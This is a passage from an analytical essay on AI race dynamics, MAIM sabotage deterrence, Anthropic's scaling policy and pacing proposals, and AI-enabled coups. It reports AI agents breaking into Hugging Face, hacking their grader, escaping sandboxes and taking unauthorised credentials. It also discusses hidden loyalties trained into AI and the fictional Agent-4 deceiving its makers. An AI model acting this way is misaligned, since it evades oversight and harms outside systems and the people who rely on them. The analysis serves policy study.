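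Tan's result appears to contradict earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that a large enough risk makes mutual restraint stable. Tan explains that they study states deciding whether to race, whereas he assumes that the rival is already racing and will not stop. We can see the difference by adding a chance *p* that the rival never deploys, in which case a state loses nothing by waiting. With the numbers above, waiting is better if *p* is above 70%. If *D* doubles to 1,000, waiting is better if *p* is above 35%. The size of the catastrophe is therefore irrelevant only when the rival is certain to deploy. In every other case a worse catastrophe is a stronger reason to wait, so a state can make the race less dangerous by persuading its rival that it might stop.

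The race gets worse if each state thinks its own system is safer. Tan adds a "saviour premium", which is *D* multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being aligned. If a state puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 70%, the premium is 50 in the example above. That is five times the cost of deployment, so the state would want to deploy first even if the system were worth nothing to it. Both states can believe their own system is safer, though at least one must be wrong. AI companies use similar reasoning about each other.

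Tan considers several remedies. One is to make a state or company post a large deposit, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to equal twice the loss from the catastrophe to bring its incentives in line with the planner's. Tan accepts that this is impossible, but a smaller deposit would still help. Inspections would calm the race while both sides knew they were far from success, but could set off a sprint once one side saw the other getting close. Tan expects a limited disaster to change little, since the prize for winning would be as large as before.

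Sharing the prize addresses the problem more directly. In the numerical example, the winner would have to give the loser about 48% of the gains before either state would wait as long as the planner. But a state that had won total dominance could break its promise to share, and the loser could not enforce it. The Soviet Union faced a milder form of this problem in 1946, when it had to decide whether to trust the United States to give up its bombs later.

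### Sabotage and the half-finished monopoly

A state that expects to lose the race can also try to stop the leader. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect great powers to sabotage any rival project that comes close to a monopoly on superintelligence, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

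*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and that its rivals could not rely on its promises. The most likely route to such a monopoly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Such a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, or end with nobody in control, so even the state's allies would have reason to be alarmed.

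Sabotage is also fairly easy at present. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground, many AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with a system's training to destroying data centres or chip factories.

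MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens an attack before the rival succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

If they are right, an attempt at monopoly will probably end half-finished, because rivals have most reason to strike when a project looks close to success. By then the state has built much of the technology, revealed its intentions and frightened everyone else, and the attack leaves it without a secure lead. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of working if nobody interferes, and rivals would stop it half the time. The chance of success is then 30%. In the earlier calculation, with *W* at 0.5 and success worth 0.8, that is just enough to justify the attempt if failure does damage of 0.1. If the sabotage starts a war and the damage is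 0.3, the chance would have to be above 50%, so the attempt is a mistake. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that states will foresee this and not try.

Critics doubt that states could tell when to strike. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress because better algorithms can partly substitute for them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong system built for much less than its American competitors had spent, and senior American officials said it surprised them. The CIA had made a similar mistake about Soviet uranium. A government could miss such an advance and lose everything, or mistake a cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance and start a needless war.

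Even good intelligence analysts would raise many false alarms if real bids for superintelligence were rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 5% chance of making a bid in any year, and that analysts detect 80% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about 30% of their alarms would be real, and over ten years there would be a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A government that expects a missed bid to be fatal will tend to accept more false alarms.

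Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want states to reduce the danger through inspections, talks and an agreed ladder of responses. They are right that rivals would be tempted to attack even without MAIM, but states can prepare sabotage secretly and alone, whereas inspections need the other side's consent. States are therefore likely to adopt sabotage, the dangerous half of the strategy, before inspections.

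Another dispute is over the red line, the act that would justify sabotage. Nuclear deterrence worked partly because everyone could recognise an attack. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no such clear line, and that victims might not know who had sabotaged them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a fully automated research programme would be clear enough, and that vague lines can work. They point out that no rival has shut down the American power grid, although nobody has said exactly which cyberattack would bring a military response. The comparison is weak because a blackout is sudden and public, while a company can hand over its research to AI gradually and in private. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that superintelligence could follow within days or weeks of full automation. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections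 put it at months or years, and that inspections would allow earlier red lines if the faster projections proved right.

It is also unclear why the threat would make anyone stop. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, have pointed out that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or its rivals destroy it. Any chance of escaping sabotage is then a reason to continue. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether sabotage could hold back a determined rival. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is still useful, because a state that carried on would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

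If that protection made projects hard to hack, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid defences that look like a drastic escalation, but many of the measures that keep saboteurs out also keep thieves out, and a company can hardly leave its most dangerous system easy to steal. They also accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work. They expect MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify, so it is at best a partial exit from the race.

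### Overtaking the winner

Brian Jackson, a researcher at RAND, questions the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that finishing first matters enormously. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) divides the competition into a sprint to build advanced AI and a marathon in which countries benefit from using it but also suffer accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handles these problems better can start late and still come out ahead.

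Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up that has the same benefits as the winner but 5% lower AI-related costs. He gives no yearly amounts, so those in the table are illustrative. Each country gains 100 a year from AI, and the runner-up starts five years after the winner.

| Winner's costs per year | Winner's net gain per year | Runner-up's net gain per year | Years until the runner-up is ahead |
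|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 905 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 105 |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 16 |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |

Good risk management outweighs a five-year lead only if AI does almost as much harm as good, or more. When accidents do little harm, being first is worth far more than being careful. Latecomers might have other advantages that the table leaves out. They can learn from the winner's mistakes, and they do not have to pay again for the sprint, which already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year in the United States.

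The argument also depends on the winner's monopoly ending. Jackson expects the technology to spread, and describes his scenarios as intermediate futures between abundance and extinction. If superintelligence gave its owner the power that Aschenbrenner expects, the owner could forbid anyone else to enter the marathon. Jackson's argument is therefore strongest if progress is gradual, and Katzke and Futerman's if it is sudden. The case for racing requires a pace in between, at which rivals can neither catch up with the leader nor see the lead coming in time to attack.

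### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Since restraint depends on what each side expects of the other, contact between the American and Chinese governments matters even when it produces no treaty. Their 2024 talks in Switzerland went badly. The Chinese delegation soon turned to American export controls, and Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials see any proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024 the two countries still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos, a system with unusual hacking abilities, alarmed both governments.

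At their September 2026 meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the dialogue and called for the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, Yeni Şafak reported in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

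On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced systems before release. The next steps were due at a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

An incident channel could prevent some false alarms. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and shut down a Chinese hospital, a prompt warning might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The channel would not reveal whether either country was close to superintelligence, and neither has promised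 not to build it. Chris McGuire, a former official of the U.S. National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

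## AI companies that build dangerous systems in order to make them safe

Governments are still arguing about whether to race for superintelligence, but several companies are already trying to build it. Some of their leaders believe it could be catastrophic, yet say they are building it partly for safety. They expect someone to develop powerful AI anyway and would rather have cautious people in the lead. Anthropic has made the most explicit case for this gamble.

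### The case for taking part

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how people build AI and how societies govern it, and rejects the view that this chance is fixed. A developer decides how carefully to train a system, how closely to inspect it and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong. The system could also help defend against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously. Anthropic's founders concluded that a careful company could lower the total risk from AI, including the risk from its competitors' systems.

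Amodei calls the mechanism a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can copy, and tries to show that careful practices attract staff and customers. His main example is hiring. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He says the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. It relies on rivals improving their practices, whereas a pivotal act would stop them from building dangerous AI.

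Critics answer that every new entrant speeds up the rest. Amodei partly agrees, writing that a company has more influence on the others if it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to start a race to the top on safety, and so draws others into both races. This is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are far from good enough. He also points out that a company can set a good example from second place, which Amodei accepts, though he thinks it works less well.

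The hiring example shows that companies will copy a practice that helps them recruit. It is little evidence of whether they would copy expensive practices, such as delaying a profitable system for months. Whether Anthropic has made the world safer depends on what its rivals would have done without it, and nobody can observe that.

### How much safety a lead can buy

A company can use a lead over its competitors for safety work only while it has one. Amodei says the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, reports that he puts them rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese systems.

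Chinese companies often publish their systems' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Freedom Bunker reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model released in November, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. A single index can overstate a model's ability, so Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months may be more accurate. Even by that estimate, an ability that a careful company withholds today could be widely available within about a year.

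The table shows the value of extra time. As before, the assumed risk of launching today is 20%. In one column, safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and in the other, half.

| Extra time for safety work | Risk if a tenth goes each year | Risk if half goes each year |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 19.8% | 18.5% |
| Three months | 19.5% | 16.8% |
| One year | 18% | 10% |
| Two years | 16% | 5% |

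A company three months ahead of its rivals could use its whole lead for safety work and still face most of the original risk, even if safety research were going very well. Larger reductions in risk take a year or more, and no single company has that much time unless its rivals slow down too.

### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its scale of AI Safety Levels required stronger safeguards for more dangerous abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's AI advanced faster than the company's ability to follow the safety procedures.

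Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the earlier version promised safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

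The new version therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix adds commitments for cases where Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

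Anthropic's promise to pause depends on a large lead over its competitors, which it is unlikely to have. A company far ahead can stop for a few months and lose little. When several companies are close together, each would lose more by pausing and is more tempted to cut corners, but the promise does not apply then.

There was a good reason to change the old policy, however. GovAI, an AI governance research group, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to overlook danger, because declaring that a model had reached a higher level would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic must publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with some outside review. It must also publish a list of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

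An Anthropic insider who pushed for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The insider accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment. In a discussion of the post on another forum, a commenter replied that if the commitment had always been conditional, Anthropic could have stated that directly in the policy.

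In the trust dilemma, a conditional promise is reasonable, since each side wants to hold back only if the other does. But someone has to show that restraint is possible before others have reason to expect it, and the original policy was an attempt to do that.

Version 3.0 of the new policy sets a threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The policy recommends that any developer that reaches it make a strong argument that even attackers backed by powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its models, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic itself promises security research, complete logs of its AI development and published reports, but does not guarantee safety. Constantin reports that in November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research.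 That month METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

### What the attempt cost in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

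According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its public share sale that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed system settings.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped from the isolated environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September. The Turkish technology site Webtekno reported that, before the second pause, an agent in training had bypassed limits on its internet access to reach a public chatbot, and agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites (*OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*). Reuters, citing the Wall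 Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they harmed or endangered people who had never agreed to the experiment. They also frightened the companies into slowing down. This is a rare case where a failure might leave the world better placed than before, though how much better depends on whether the caution lasts.

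### Buying time together

Amodei responded to the short lead by asking everyone to slow down. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Amodei also feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

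He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

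Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now there is plenty to study, and he believes "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. By the table above, this is plausible if safety research removes about half the risk each year, but the gain is modest if it removes only a tenth.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote that Amodei was right. He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse but does nothing about a system that is dangerous inside the laboratory.

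Governments were less willing. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the dangers of commercial competition but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in that position has an interest in preserving its lead, even if its fears are sincere.

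The race continued through the autumn. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic released its most powerful models so far on 9 November. Anthropic went public ten days later and raised $81.3 billion. Its prospectus described continuous, overlapping releases as essential to staying at the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with long delays.

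On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. It had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it would not use that model for research on its successors. He asked Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer, along with outside testing and the power to block dangerous models. If the leading companies are three months apart, a company that waits that long alone loses between two-thirds and all of its lead, but if every company waits, they all keep their places. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic's own measures are experiments rather than permanent commitments.

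OpenAI answered the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, written by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people and would allow them to be raised as safeguards improve. Developers would first have to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Webtekno notes that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that companies would struggle to compare their perplexity scores, and that Altman and Brockman did not propose anyone to enforce the limits.

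Some critics thought Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for an AI slowdown was far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a law to ban superintelligence. Thezvi supports much of Amodei's plan but says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Checking each other's promises was supposed to be the easy step, so this is a bad sign for the harder ones.

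### Several gamblers at once

Each company tends to judge its own attempt separately, but the world bears the combined risk. Suppose three companies each make an attempt with a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three avoid catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% risk. With ten companies, the risk is about 65%.

A good bet can become a bad one when several companies take it. Suppose that *W*, the value of waiting, is 0.8, and that survival always leads to the good secure state. One company acting alone gives the world a 0.9 chance of reaching that state, which is better than waiting, but three companies independently taking the same bet reduce the chance to 0.73, which is worse. The odds fall faster with more desperate gambles. Someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed might accept a 90% chance of losing control,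 but if three groups did so independently, the chance of avoiding disaster would be one in a thousand.

AI companies' risks are probably not independent, because the companies hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar training methods. The table shows how the total changes if the companies share a flaw, or if one company's success stops the others from trying.

| Three attempts, each with a 10% risk | Chance of catastrophe |
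|---|---|
| Independent, and all go ahead | 27% |
| About half of each risk comes from a shared flaw | 19% |
| A shared flaw is the only danger | 10% |
| One at a time, each with a 30% chance of a success that ends the others' attempts | 20% |
| One at a time, and any attempt without a catastrophe ends the others' | 10% |

If every company's system has the same flaw, the companies' attempts tend to succeed or fail together. This lowers the total risk and makes the first success good evidence about the next attempt. But it weakens another of Amodei's arguments, that carefully built AI could defend against careless AI, because the defenders would fail along with the attackers. The race to the top may make shared flaws more likely, since companies copy one another's safety methods. Copying a good method still lowers every company's risk.

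The last two rows depend on whether one company's success ends the other attempts. If a safe system only earns money for its owner, the other companies continue and the total climbs back towards 27%. The winner would have to stop its rivals by force, with all the dangers of a pivotal act, or persuade governments to stop them. Amodei's strategy does neither by itself, so his company's success would leave most of the other risks in place.

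The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's claim that it reduces the overall risk. Suppose two companies each run an independent 10% risk and a more careful one runs 5%. The total is 23%, compared with 19% if the careful company stays out. Its presence lowers the total only if the other two would otherwise be more dangerous, with risks above about 12% each. If a reckless company with a 10% risk would otherwise take its place, the total without it would be 27%, and joining is clearly better. If its presence has instead raised the others' risk from 9% to 10% by making them hurry, the total without it would have been 17%. The dispute between Anthropic and its critics depends on differences of a few percentage points, which nobody knows how to measure.

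### What would count as success

If one company built a safe and profitable model, the danger from everybody else's models would remain. Success would require every developer able to build a superintelligence, including the makers of open models, to meet a high standard of safety. It would also require something to hold them to that standard after the present leaders lose interest or fall behind. A voluntary race to the top cannot provide this alone, as Amodei comes close to admitting when he asks for legislation.

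The more likely good result is a partial success. Outside evaluators, shared methods and a slower pace might lower the risk for a few years, until open models catch up or a new company ignores the standards.

The bet would have failed if the careful companies had sped up the race without making their rivals much safer. This could happen without a dramatic accident. Anthropic might lose its lead and influence, or drop one precaution after another to keep them, and more capable systems would then arrive sooner than they otherwise would have. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Thezvi sees no explanation of why the company would realize this in time or keep the promise. Even if it did stop, its competitors would still benefit from its former staff and published methods.

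## A seizure of power with the help of AI

AI companies worry mostly about losing control of their systems. If they solve that problem and somebody builds a superintelligence that reliably follows its operators' orders, the danger lies in who the operators are and what they want. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the nonprofit Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy.

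### Why coups need other people

Davidson discussed the report with Filan (2025) in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, and they began with how people stage coups without AI. Someone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to take the capital and officials to keep the government running. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn someone. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev but failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

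Suppose a coup needs twenty commanders, each 90% likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is about 12%. If AI replaces all but three of them, the chance that the remaining three obey is about 73%. Real commanders don't decide independently, because many wait to see who is winning. A coup that looks certain to succeed therefore gains supporters quickly, but the plotters still have to reach that point without anyone reporting them.

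### How AI could replace them

One of the three risk factors that Davidson and his colleagues describe is AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer to one person. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, gives the example of a president who claims the right to command military AI as commander-in-chief. If the developers were in a hurry and trained the systems mainly to follow orders, the systems might obey any order that was not flagrantly illegal.

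Hidden loyalty is harder to guard against. An AI's developers could train it to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. Davidson and his colleagues imagine military robots that pass every security test, then carry out a coup after the army deploys them. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and few people would be able to notice.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, such as superhuman planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. A few officials or executives with sole use of them might gain power for a long time without breaking any law. For example, a politician with far better AI advice than any rival could get might win one contest after another and take control of the institutions that could have objected.

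In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues note that if a company's AI openly follows its chief executive's orders, they could also order it to make the next generation secretly obedient to the chief executive. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would probably be legal, so training the AI to follow the law would not prevent it.

### Safeguards

Davidson and his colleagues want AI developers to write and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, search their systems for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier so that one hidden loyalty cannot affect the whole army.

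Kokotajlo and colleagues add that developers could train military AI to obey its best interpretation of the law in a constitutional crisis, or to leave the matter to human soldiers. AI systems that do research could help with almost anything except secretly changing the goals of later systems. Many people, assisted by their own AI, could monitor any use of the most dangerous capabilities.

If these measures work, AI could make coups harder than they are now. A plotter can search a human army for officers who will obey an illegal order, but thousands of copies of one AI system share the same training and would probably all refuse. If that training is flawed or someone has tampered with it, though, they may all obey. A rule that AI systems stay out of a crisis is also safe only while human soldiers can still decide the outcome. Once machines have replaced most of those soldiers, an AI army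 that does nothing leaves the lawful government undefended.

The timing of the safeguards matters because they often restrain the same people who would have to adopt them. A president who already commands an obedient AI army has little reason to accept limits on it. Before then, leaders may accept the safeguards out of principle, or because each fears that someone else will seize power.

### Existing checks, rivals and secrecy

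Courts, legislatures, a free press and officers who swear loyalty to a constitution have stopped would-be rulers in democracies before. But courts depend on other people to carry out their judgments, and an officer's oath offers no protection once AI has replaced the officer. Armies also change slowly. In *AI 2027*, bureaucracy delays the Pentagon's adoption of AI in 2026. Such delays could leave years in which human soldiers can still refuse to help seize power, unless fear of a rival country persuades the government to skip the usual tests.

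Rival companies are another check. If the leading developers are only a few months apart, as Amodei says, a plotter in one company would face competitors with similar systems and the skill to expose a hidden loyalty. A three-month lead might be too short to build an army but long enough to manipulate an election. The gap between what developers have and what the public can use may also be widening. Anthropic's halt to general releases of new frontier models protects people from criminals, but it somewhat increases the danger of an insider seizing power, because the company's staff have more exclusive access than before.

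Many engineers work on a major model today, so a conspiracy among them to give it hidden loyalties would be hard to keep secret. If each of fifty people independently had a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance of secrecy would be about 36%. With five people it would be about 90%. As AI takes over the research, which is already happening in the leading companies, fewer people would be involved and the secret would be easier to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could replace some of the lost witnesses if they get full access.

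A plotter also has to trust the AI. Someone who replaces human soldiers with machines has nobody left to stop them if they have goals of their own, so an attempted coup could end in extinction or rule by the AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, which gives a plotter good reason to wait. But this deterrent disappears as researchers solve the alignment problem. Progress in safety research makes a coup more attractive, so the safeguards against one need to improve along with it.

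### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings to their forecast, both starting from the same crisis. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI called Agent-4 that seems to be working against its makers, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. After a leak to the press, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending the company races on and humanity dies out, while in the other the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

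The company then locks the shared memory that lets half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside experts. They question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can read. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so the company loses its lead.

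To win back the lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The leaders of the closed projects get seats on the committee, which now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Some members fantasise about ruling the world but fear that their allies or the AI would betray them.

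The committee adopts two rules. Every member must approve any change to the document that sets the AI's goals, and every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly ask it for help against the others. Over the next few months, a series of safer systems leads to Safer-4, an aligned superintelligence.

In July 2028 Safer-4 makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which is misaligned and betrays its own government. Both countries agree to replace their chips with ones that can run only an AI built to enforce the treaty. The risk of war between them falls. In the American election that year, the committee gives both parties equal access to superhuman advice, and the Vice President wins. By 2030 a bloodless coup organised by AI has brought elections to China, and most countries have joined a world government under obvious American control.

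In this scenario, alignment has succeeded, humanity has survived and the yearly chance of extinction may be very low, but an unelected committee still controls the AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this arrangement cannot last, because people would eventually demand that the committee give up its power. The committee could comply, or it could end democracy and probably keep its power indefinitely. They consider both outcomes plausible and give no odds. If the two were equally likely, with surrender worth 1 and bad lock-in worth 0.1, this future would be worth 0.55, barely more than the 0.5 assigned to waiting in the earlier example.

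### The steps that decide who rules

The two rules matter most if the AI enforces them. If each member of a committee of fifteen independently has a 40% chance of being willing to keep power permanently, the chance that a majority is willing is about 21%. If each member's chance is 60%, the chance of a willing majority is about 79%, but the chance that all fifteen are willing is still less than one in two thousand. Requiring unanimity is therefore a strong protection, provided that the AI refuses orders from a majority that tries to get around the rule. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that a ruling faction might purge members who object, or buy them off with small concessions, and then only the majority would matter.

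Closing the rival projects removes five companies that could have exposed a plot, but it also puts their leaders on the committee, where they distrust OpenBrain and one another. That distrust keeps the election fair. Some members support equal access on principle, while others worry that someone will reveal any cheating to Congress or the press.

Congress can also provide a way out if the committee splits. Neither side can then use the AI freely against the other, and members who favour democracy can ask Congress for help. Control might pass to Congress and, from there, back to the public. If the committee is united, Congress can do very little, because AI systems loyal to the committee are already at work throughout the government and the army.

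Public pressure is weaker than it appears in the story. The company releases Safer-4 and instructs it to improve public feeling about AI, and its successor smooths over dissent. The AI advisers on people's phones answer honestly "except on certain topics". If those topics include the committee, many people may never learn what to demand. Most government revenue also comes from AI companies, so a ruler would no longer depend on taxes from people's work, and a strike would achieve little.

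Surrender to Congress would leave open whether the AI should weigh everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans. The committee debates these questions but mostly avoids them. A world government that answered only to American voters would also be a secure state for the rest of humanity, though probably a worse one.

A single story is weak evidence for any of this. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, calls the forecast a work of fiction and points out that one of its creators has moved its dates back. The delay matters little here, because a struggle over the committee could happen in 2028 or 2038. It matters more that the creators chose how the story ends. They found the hopeful "slowdown" ending harder to write because they had to steer towards a good outcome from a bad position. They say that its assumptions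 about alignment are optimistic, and they stress that they are not recommending it. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario, but the slowdown ending shows how people might keep control of AI without showing how likely they are to share that control.

### One project or several

To reduce the danger from racing, a government might merge its country's AI projects from the start. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), to which Hadshar contributed, compares this with keeping several separate projects.

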